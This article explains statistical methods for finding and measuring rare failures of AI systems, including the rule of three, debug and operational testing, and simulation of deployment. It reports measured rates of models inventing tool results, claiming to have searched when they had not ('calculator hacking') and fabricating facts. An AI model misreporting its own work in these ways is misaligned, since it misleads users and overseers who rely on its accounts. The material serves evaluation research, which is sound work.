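# Choosing test inputs to find and measure rare failures of AI systems

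## Why a clean test result says little about rare failures

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually tests the system on a set of inputs and checks the outputs for things the system must not do, such as explaining how to make a poison, deleting a customer's database or lying about its own work. Finding no such failures is some evidence that the system is safe to release, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test compared with the scale of use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in a test of a few thousand inputs, yet it would occur about 10,000 times in every billion queries.

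One reason to expect rare failures in language models is that training reduces a model's average error, which barely changes when the model fails badly on a few unusual inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes some very bad outputs to this cause. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) give another reason, which is that freshly trained models often have a high rate of undesirable outputs, and later safety training only makes them improbable.

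### Basic terms

A *test input* is any prompt, conversation, image or scenario that a tester gives a system to check it. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs the system receives in real use, including how often each occurs. For a general chatbot, the mix might include many requests for homework help, some questions about drug doses and, very occasionally, a message from someone planning an attack. A *rare case*, such as that last message, is an input that makes up a very small share of the deployment distribution, however important the answer may be.

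The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For example, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a model to score each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above. A *monitor* is a model or rule that scores inputs or outputs for danger and raises an alarm when a score reaches the *alarm threshold*. A monitor can itself be the system under test, in which case a dangerous input that scores below the threshold is a failure.

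The *failure rate* is the share of uses, over the deployment distribution, in which the system does what it must not do. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write this kind of quantity as

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M$ is the model, and $C$ is a check that equals 1 when the output has the unwanted property. The same model can have a very different $p$ under a different $D$, so a failure rate means little until the tester says which distribution it refers to.

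### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently and at random from the deployment distribution, runs the system once on each, and has a grader that makes no mistakes. Each test then fails with probability $p$ and passes with probability $1-p$. Because the tests are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, which leaves

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

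If a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 inputs will find no failures about 90.5% of the time ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$). With a million uses a day, the same system would fail about 100 times daily.

For small $p$ the formula is very close to $1 - e^{-np}$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of failures. That chance is 9.5% when $np$ is 0.1, 63% when $np$ is 1, and 95% when $np$ is 3.

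In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used automated graders to count misbehaviour in a filtered subset of ChatGPT traffic after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 assistant turns, they found 110.2 cases of disallowed sexual content, 35.2 of "calculator hacking" (the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search) and 3.7 of disallowed self-harm content. A random sample of 1,000 turns would have had about a 67% chance of including any disallowed sexual content, 30% for calculator hacking and under 4% for disallowed self-harm content. Much rarer failures can matter more. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The expected number of failures, $np$, is again 0.1, so the chance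 of seeing at least one is about 9.5%.

### The rule of three

A clean run does rule some failure rates out. By the usual convention, a tester rejects any value of $p$ under which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. By this *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests without a failure is about $3/n$. The exact bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 0.299% at $n = 1{,}000$, compared with 0.3% from the rule. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

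The rule comes from medicine, where people have long had to interpret the absence of complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of more than 30 patients. Drug regulators ask for the same calculation when a trial has not shown a particular side effect, according to the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

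| Random tests, all clean | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure would have shown up | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column multiplies the number of uses by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to turn test results into expected failures in deployment. A clean run of 1,000 inputs is still consistent with up to 3,000 failures per million uses. Lowering that bound to one failure per million uses requires about 3 million clean tests.

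Measuring a failure rate takes more samples than showing that it is below a given level. The standard error of a measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 10 million samples. A run of 300,000 samples with no failures would be enough to put the rate below 1 in 100,000.

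The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. If the true rate were $3/n$ or higher, at most one such run in twenty would come out clean, but the true rate may be far below $3/n$, or zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic when doctors use the bound as their estimate of a risk, and the pessimism compounds when they combine several such figures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "It is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends a Bayesian calculation that starts from what the analyst already knows.

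That advice is somewhat useful for AI systems, because a developer often has measured rates for the previous model. Williams and colleagues found that assuming those rates would stay the same predicted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour about as well overall as their own simulation did. But past rates are little help in predicting a new kind of failure, such as calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1.

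The rule of three also depends on the assumptions behind the detection formula, and most of them are doubtful in real tests. One is that the grader will notice a failure that occurs only once. Williams and colleagues assumed instead that their audit would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten such types. With about 700,000 sampled items, the smallest rate they could claim to detect was 0.00286%, or roughly 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given roughly 1 in 233,000.

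The tester also has to fix $n$ in advance and report whatever comes out. Developers more often find a failure, patch it, test again and stop when the results look good. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that a bound built for a fixed number of tests is no longer guaranteed to hold when developers test this way. Suppose a system's true failure rate is $3/n$ and the developer's patches do nothing. Each run of $n$ tests has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so over ten runs the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. It bounds the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure the developer has not yet seen. After an entirely clean run, that probability is the whole failure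 rate.

Finally, the bound applies to the deployment distribution as a whole. The rule also works for a subgroup, but $n$ is then the number of tests from that subgroup. If 50 of the 1,000 clean tests were questions about drug doses, the bound for such questions is about 6%. A kind of input that makes up 1 in 10,000 uses was probably not in the test at all, in which case the clean result is no evidence about how the system handles it.

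### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A low failure rate can arise in two different ways. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each input has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour in a single response. Jones and colleagues call this the input's *elicitation probability* and use it to forecast failures too rare for direct testing. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the deployment distribution, and very different sets of probabilities can have the same average.

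Suppose two systems each have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. System A always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. System B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time, whatever the input. A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 random inputs has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one failure in either system.

Suppose the tester runs each of those 1,000 inputs 100 times. For system B, this amounts to 100,000 independent tests, and the chance of seeing a failure rises above 99.99%. For system A, the chance stays at 9.5%, because the first run of each input already shows whether it is one of the bad ones, and the other 99,000 runs add nothing. Finding A's failure takes new inputs, preferably ones found by deliberately searching for failures.

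Jones and colleagues have a measure that separates the two. *Behavior frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of one half, say, it would be 1 in 10,000 for system A and zero for system B. Their *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ inputs once,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of input $i$. This one registers both systems, since many small probabilities add up over a large number of uses.

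Both patterns appear in experiments. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out most chance slips. In one problem, a juggler has some golf balls and a fraction of them are blue. They ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, at low reasoning effort, and about 82% of its failures on this problem came on versions where the fraction was 2/7. With 84 golf balls, for example, the model answered 12 instead of 24. It is unclear whether still rarer failures cluster as neatly, because the models tested were small and cheap, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to analyse.

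Angell and colleagues studied the other pattern by giving five small open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable word at each step, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

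With that many answers, even rare grader errors matter. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would produce a hit on about 63% of requests from false alarms alone. But the actual grader found a harmful answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%, at least if the grader errs about equally often on both models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also shows the effect of repetition. Its estimated failure rates start near zero with few answers per prompt and rise as the number grows.

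### Three choices of test input

A tester can use *representative inputs*, which are drawn at random from the deployment distribution or a close stand-in for it. *Near-threshold inputs* have monitor scores close to the alarm threshold, on either side. *Rare-case inputs* are built or collected because they are uncommon in use and serious when they occur.

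## Deciding whether to look for failures or to measure how often they happen

Which of these inputs to use depends on whether the tester wants to find failures so that the developer can fix them, or to know how often the system will fail in use. Software engineers call the search for failures *debug testing*. The tester picks inputs that look likely to make the system fail. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs from the deployment distribution (which software engineers call the operational profile) and observes any failures that occur.

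In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) compares looking for failures (debug testing) to driving lessons, and measuring how often they happen (operational testing) to a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. The number of mistakes in lessons would be a poor estimate of the learner's later accident rate. Red-teaming (attacking a model to make it misbehave) is debug testing. Zhao puts difficult benchmarks closer to debug testing too, because their mix of tasks doesn't match any particular user's work. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT traffic is operational testing.

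The number of faults a tester finds is also a poor guide to how much the system has improved. In Adams's classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, according to Zhao. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at over 60%. On either figure, a developer could fix many faults and barely reduce the number of failures. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

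### The delivered-reliability model

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how reliable the program is after the developer has fixed everything the tests found. Most earlier comparisons used the probability that a method would produce at least one failure.

Their model program gives one fixed answer to each input. The inputs on which it fails fall into sets, and a single fix cures each set. Frankl and colleagues avoid calling such a set a fault, because two programmers may fix the same failure in different ways, but the word is convenient here. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a random use hits fault $i$, and $d_i$ the probability that a single debug test hits it. The model assumes that:

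- the faults do not overlap, so the failure rate is the sum of the $q_i$;
- the tests are independent of each other;
- the tester notices every failure;
- whoever finds a failure makes the same fix, which removes the whole fault and creates no new failures.

A fault survives $T$ debug tests with probability $(1-d_i)^T$, and if it survives it still adds $q_i$ to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after testing and fixing is therefore

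$$E_{\text{debug}} = \sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T, \qquad E_{\text{operational}} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T$$

With a single fault, debug testing produces the better program whenever $d > q$. If the same budget pays for $T_D$ debug tests or $T_O$ operational tests, the condition is roughly $d\,T_D > q\,T_O$. A red-teaming attempt that costs 50 times as much as a random test therefore has to be more than 50 times as likely to hit the fault.

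When a program has several faults, debug testing is sure to do better if $d_i$ is greater than $q_i$ for every fault. Frankl and colleagues suspect that testers who trust debug testing usually have this condition in mind, but it's a strong assumption. If it doesn't hold, a tester can find many faults and still deliver the worse program.

Suppose a program has one fault that comes up in 1 of 1,000 uses and 100 faults that each come up in 1 of 10 million, and a debug test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting any given fault, frequent or rare. After 1,000 debug tests, the tester has found and fixed nearly ten faults on average, but there is only a 9.5% chance that the frequent fault is among them, so the expected failure rate is still about 914 per million uses. An operational tester who runs 1,000 tests finds and fixes 0.64 faults on average, almost always the frequent one, which leaves an expected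 failure rate of about 378 per million uses. Frankl and colleagues call this kind of case the "debugger's nightmare".

Debug testing does better when the tester has a good idea of where the frequent faults are. In one example, a program has one fault that comes up in 1 of 1,000 uses and 19 that each come up in 1 of 10,000. The debug tester sorts the inputs into 20 groups, or strata, with one fault in each, and divides the tests equally among them. The frequent fault causes 5% of the tests in its stratum to fail, while each of the others causes only 1 in 100,000 to fail. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two rates are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the rate is 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing, which has found almost none of the 19 smaller faults. The better method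 can therefore change partway through a project, and the tester can't tell when, because that depends on faults nobody has found yet.

Another of their examples shows how good the tester's intuition has to be. A program fails in 1.5% of uses, with one large fault accounting for 1% and five small ones for 0.1% each. The developer wants a failure rate of 1% or less and can run only six tests. A debug tester who runs one test in each of six strata has a 50% chance of hitting each small fault and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with about 9% for an operational tester. But meeting the target requires finding and fixing either the large fault or all five small ones. The debug tester has a 4.1% chance of doing that, while the operational tester has a 5.8% chance because all six tests could hit the large fault.

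These comparisons treat the program's faults as known. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) extends the model to a population of programs with different faults. In its main example, a program can have up to 10 large faults, each present with probability 10% and triggered in 2 of 1,000 uses. It can also have up to 20 small faults, each present with probability 90% and triggered in 2 of 100,000 uses. Debug tests are equally good at finding either kind.

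After 16,384 tests, the average failure rate is the same under debug testing and operational testing. But about 10% of the debug-tested programs still have at least one large fault, while almost none of the operationally tested programs do. After twice as many tests, the average failure rate under debug testing is less than a sixth of the rate under operational testing, yet 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still have a large fault. A developer about to release one system may care more about that 1.2% than about the average.

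### Weighing frequency against severity

The model treats all failures as equally bad. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest applying the results separately to each level of severity. For AI systems, ignoring severity can reverse the conclusion about which approach is better.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours in 1,000 of every million uses and recommends a dangerous drug dose in 1 of every million. Its failure rate is 1,001 per million uses. A method that finds only the dosage fault lets developers fix it and lower this rate by about 0.1%, while a method that finds only the opening-hours fault lets them lower it by 99.9%.

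If wrong opening hours count as one unit of harm and a dangerous dose counts as 10,000, the opening-hours fault causes 1,000 units of expected harm per million uses and the dosage fault causes 10,000. Fixing the dosage fault removes 91% of the harm, compared with 9% for the opening-hours fault.

To put severity into the model, multiply each term by $h_i$, the harm that one failure from fault $i$ causes:

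$$H = \sum_i h_i\,q_i\,(1-d_i)^T$$

For operational testing, $d_i$ is equal to $q_i$. Suppose that one tester runs 3,000 random inputs, while another runs 3,000 difficult dosage questions, of which 1 in 100 triggers the dosage fault and none involves opening hours. The expected results after fixing are:

| Method | Failures per million uses | Harm per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 1,001 | 11,000 |
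| Operational testing | 51 | 10,020 |
| Debug testing with dosage questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Operational testing leaves about one twentieth as many failures as debug testing, but about ten times as much harm.

The harm figures can be rough. The opening-hours fault is 1,000 times as frequent, so the dosage fault matters more if a dangerous dose is more than 1,000 times as bad as wrong opening hours, and few people would dispute that it is. The dosage fault's frequency is a bigger problem, because nobody has measured it. If the fault came up once in 100 million uses, its expected harm would be 100 units per million uses, and the opening-hours fault would matter more. Debug testing can show that the dosage fault exists, but it doesn't measure the frequency needed to rank it.

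Still, debug testing is often the only option for severe failures. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, mostly criticize targeted tests, but they regard them as the only way to address catastrophic failures, which may otherwise be discovered too late. Frankl and colleagues similarly describe debug testing as the only option with some hope of improving a program that already fails very rarely. They add that it may find only trivial faults, and that even when it works, it can't show how reliable the program has become.

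To apply their advice about levels of severity, a tester can set a tolerable failure rate for each level and work out how many random tests without a failure would support it. If the clinic can tolerate wrong opening hours in 1 of 1,000 uses, it needs about 3,000 such tests by the rule of three, which is feasible. If it can tolerate a dangerous dose in only 1 of 10 million uses, it needs about 30 million. That is probably impractical, especially if doctors have to check the answers, so it is better to search for dangerous doses directly.

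### Random testing against testing by partition

The delivered-reliability model grew out of an older debate about *partition testing*, in which the tester sorts all possible inputs into groups and tests at least one from each. A safety test with a few prompts for every category of harm is an example. The alternative is random testing, which draws the same number of inputs without regard to group.

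Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two early books on software testing. Myers called random testing probably the poorest way to design tests, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for a program's final test. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos used simulations to compare random testing with partition testing, in which they ran one test in each of 25 or 50 strata. Each stratum had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. This setup seems to favour partition testing, since one test is nearly certain to expose a stratum with the higher rate. Even so, partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests.

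Hamlet and Taylor reran the simulation with different numbers of strata and different failure rates. Random testing was always at least 80% as likely to find a failure as partition testing. But they point out that the average failure rate in the original simulation was about 4%, which is much too high for a released program. When they changed the model so that random inputs rarely reached the strata with the highest failure rates, partition testing's advantage grew slightly, and in one case random testing was 77% as effective. They concluded that partition testing helps only by sending more tests to places where failures are likely, and that covering every category is not much use in itself.

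They also considered tests that find no failures. Testing one input from each of 100 strata without a failure gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. A much lower bound requires a very large number of random tests with no failures, and in their view no clever choice of strata can replace those tests.

Weyuker and Jeng replaced the simulations with proofs in 1991. They showed that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all strata contain the same number of inputs and get the same number of tests. The reason is short. Let $\theta_i$ be the failure rate in stratum $i$, and $\theta$ the average over all $k$ strata. With one test in each stratum, partition testing misses every failure with probability $\prod_i(1-\theta_i)$, and random testing does so with probability $(1-\theta)^k$. A product of numbers with a fixed average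 is largest when they are all equal, so

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\theta_i) \le (1-\theta)^k$$

The two sides are equal only when every stratum has the same failure rate. With strata of unequal size, partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. Chen and colleagues describe a later proof that partition testing is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, if each stratum gets a number of tests in proportion to its size. This is the only allocation with that guarantee.

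For example, suppose that 0.9% of all inputs cause a failure, and that a tester with 100 tests divides the inputs into a large stratum (90% of inputs) and a small one (10%). The chance of finding at least one failure is:

| Location of the failures | Random testing | 50 tests in each stratum | 90 tests in the large stratum, 10 in the small |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the large stratum | 59.5% | 39.5% | 59.5% |
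| All in the small stratum | 59.5% | 99.1% | 61.1% |

The equal split is a bet that the small stratum is the dangerous one. Proportional allocation is more cautious, but its gains are small. In one experiment with errors planted in published programs, a proportional method was on average about 7.5% more effective than random testing.

These proofs assume that the tester has no idea where the failures are and that all inputs are equally likely. They judge a method by its chance of finding at least one failure, the measure that Frankl and colleagues rejected. Gutjahr (1999) questioned another assumption, that the failure rates are fixed and known. When he treated them as uncertain, partition testing did better against random testing than the earlier studies had suggested. This makes sense because a second test in the same stratum partly repeats what the tester learned from the first, so the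 tester learns more by spreading tests across strata.

The main lesson for rare failures of AI systems is probably Hamlet and Taylor's, that a long list of harm categories with a few prompts in each is not much better than a random sample unless failures are concentrated in some of the categories. A tester with good reason to suspect dosage questions should test those heavily and accept a worse result if the suspicion is wrong.

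### How far the model carries over to AI systems

Zhao and colleagues apply these ideas to self-driving cars. They treat driving large numbers of ordinary miles as operational testing, and staging dangerous scenarios as closer to debug testing. Showing that a car is safe by mileage alone would take millions or billions of miles, so the industry prefers scenarios. But even if a car passes every scenario on a list, testers don't know the remaining crash risk unless they also know how often each scenario occurs on the road. Zhao and colleagues find that neither method is always better, as Frankl and colleagues found for ordinary software.

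The assumption that a fault can be fixed once it is found fits AI systems worst. In conventional software, a programmer who finds a fault can often change the line of code responsible. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this kind of bug fixing is impossible when a learned system fails to detect an obstacle in front of a car, and that such a system will always have some shortcomings. Wiesbrock concludes that developers can only interpret test results statistically, using test sets representative of the conditions in which the system operates.

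Developers do respond to failures in language models, usually by training the model further or by adding a filter. But training on a failure may cure only the examples used or a much wider set of inputs, and it may cause failures elsewhere. If it removes a share $c$ of fault $i$ and adds new failures at rate $r$, the failure rate changes by

$$r - c\,q_i$$

Suppose the clinic's developer retrains the chatbot and removes the dosage fault, but the new version fails in some other way in 1 of 100,000 uses. The failure rate rises by 9 per million uses, but the retraining still reduces total harm if the new failures cause less than 1,000 units of harm each on average. The original model can't represent this trade-off because it treats every fix as an improvement.

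The share $c$ is also hard to predict. One small model in the previous section often failed on a problem about golf balls when the fraction was 2/7. Training on those cases might teach the model to handle only 2/7 in that problem, or fractions in general. Frankl and colleagues noticed that with ordinary programs, too, the way a tester finds a failure can affect the tester's guess about its cause, and therefore the fix. If a red-teamer gets a dangerous answer by using an odd phrase, the developer may train against the phrase without stopping the model from giving that answer to other prompts.

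A developer who retrains therefore has to test new inputs similar to the one that failed, to see how widely the fix works, and a new random sample, to see whether the system as a whole has become worse. Rerunning the old debug tests is not enough because, as Hamlet and Taylor observe, passing a test means little once the developer has fixed the faults it was designed to find. If retraining doesn't work, finding the failure is still useful, because the developer can block certain requests, limit access or delay the release. The delivered-reliability model leaves out this benefit because it includes only the gains from repairs.

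Randomness in the model's answers is less of a problem. If each input has an elicitation probability, $q_i$ becomes the average probability of that kind of failure over the deployment distribution, and $d_i$ becomes the same average over the debug tests. The survival formulas still hold as long as one observed failure is enough to prompt the repair. The assumption that the tester notices every failure is much less safe, because graders make mistakes.

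The weak point of operational testing is that the tester has to know the deployment distribution. Chen and colleagues list the usual objections: a new product has no record of use, its use may change, and different people use it differently. These objections apply especially to general-purpose AI systems. Zhao argues that the same language model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, so any claim about reliability should specify the users and conditions it covers.

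Recent attempts to supply the missing distribution show how far there is to go. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no real usage data, so it used benchmark datasets as a substitute and weighted them by size. The resulting mix reflects how many questions the benchmarks' creators wrote, which may have little to do with what users ask. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) starts from a log of real use or a stated usage mix, and allows for uncertainty in it with a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If $m_k$ of the $M$ uses in the log belong to stratum $k$, the method puts that stratum's expected share of use between

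$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ sets how much weight the starting assumptions get. With $s = 2$ and a log of 1,000 uses, a stratum that never appears could have an expected share anywhere from zero to about 0.2%. For a rare case, that range is too wide to settle whether its frequency makes it worth worrying about.

Even a perfect log of past use would not capture users who look for failures on purpose. A prompt that gets around a model's safety training might come up by accident once in 100 million uses, and then thousands of times a day after someone posts it online. Zhao separates claims about reliability from arguments about safety and security, which need their own analysis of hazards and threats. If attackers are looking for a failure, how often it occurred in past use is a poor guide to its importance, and the tester has to search for it much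 as an attacker would.

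## Testing on a fair sample of real use

A new model has no record of use, so testers need another source of representative inputs. Recent conversations with the previous model are the obvious choice, since most of the same people will probably make similar requests of the new one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built a test called *deployment simulation* from such conversations and compared its forecasts with what the models did after release.

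### How the simulation works

Suppose a user asked the old model about a tax form, got an answer and then asked a follow-up question. The simulation keeps the conversation up to the follow-up question, throws away the old model's reply to it, and has the new model write a reply instead. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
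2. Have the candidate model, which the developer is thinking of releasing, write the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
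5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r_c(X)$ the rate when people actually use $X$. The forecast for a new model $X$ with predecessor $Y$ is then

$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

This works well if the simulated conditions match the product and people talk to $X$ much as they talked to $Y$.

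The old model's earlier replies stay in the prefix, so the new model continues a conversation that it might have handled differently from the start. The new model also writes only one reply, so the simulation doesn't capture how it and the user would react to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or unsafe advice about self-harm, and the other nine are mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. They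 also ran the method retrospectively on the earlier releases.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses *challenging prompts*, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Failing 5% of such prompts says nothing direct about the failure rate in use, so for each kind of content the researchers fitted a line to the three earlier models,

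$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the share of challenging prompts a model failed and $q$ is its failure rate in real use. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the fitted equation. The other simple forecast assumes that every rate stays where it was under the previous model.

### Predicting whether failures become more common

Just knowing whether a failure will become more or less common is useful for a release decision. Nine kinds of harmful content have challenging prompts, which gives 27 predictions over three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 20 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times.

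This gap probably overstates the difference. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The simulation got all three right, but on very little data. Its estimated rate of extremist content for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, up from 0.8 in a simulation of GPT-5.2. If each simulation used about 200,000 prefixes, that is only two or three flagged replies against one or two. Without extremist content, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10.

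Still, challenging prompts can miss changes in real use, as some of the other cases show. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, failing 2.9% of them compared with 2.1%. In real use, the rate of such failures fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, matching the simulation's forecast. The challenging prompts cover only situations in which older models failed, so they can't detect changes in other situations.

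### Predicting the rates

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. That was also the median error over all the forecasts, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), though the worst errors were about ten times as large. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 were:

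| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

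Lying about tools, which includes inventing their results, became more than three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer who had assumed no change would have missed the increase. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model only pretends to search, would nearly disappear, and its rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

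The same graders labelled the simulated replies and the real ones. If they miss half of the fabricated facts in both sets, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high as either. The comparison after release shows how well the simulation predicts the graders' counts, but someone still has to check the graders' accuracy separately.

Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence on whether the audit in step 3 can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It was the only significant new kind that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases, and an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour. They also ran the audit when OpenAI already knew about the problem.

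### The preregistered tests

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use, the researchers registered their forecasts and the tests they would apply to them. If a forecast gives a failure the probability $p$, and the graders then find it in $K$ of $N$ real replies, the forecast's penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A lower penalty means the actual count was less surprising under the forecast. To compare two methods, the test takes the difference between their penalties for each kind of misbehaviour and averages the differences. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine kinds of content have challenging prompts, so there are $2^9 = 512$ ways to assign signs to the differences. The p-value is the share of these in which the average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average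 does.

In the final analysis, the simulation did better than the challenging prompts ($p = 0.0469$, or 24 of the 512 assignments). The results did not support the claim that it did better than assuming the previous model's rates ($p = 0.6567$).

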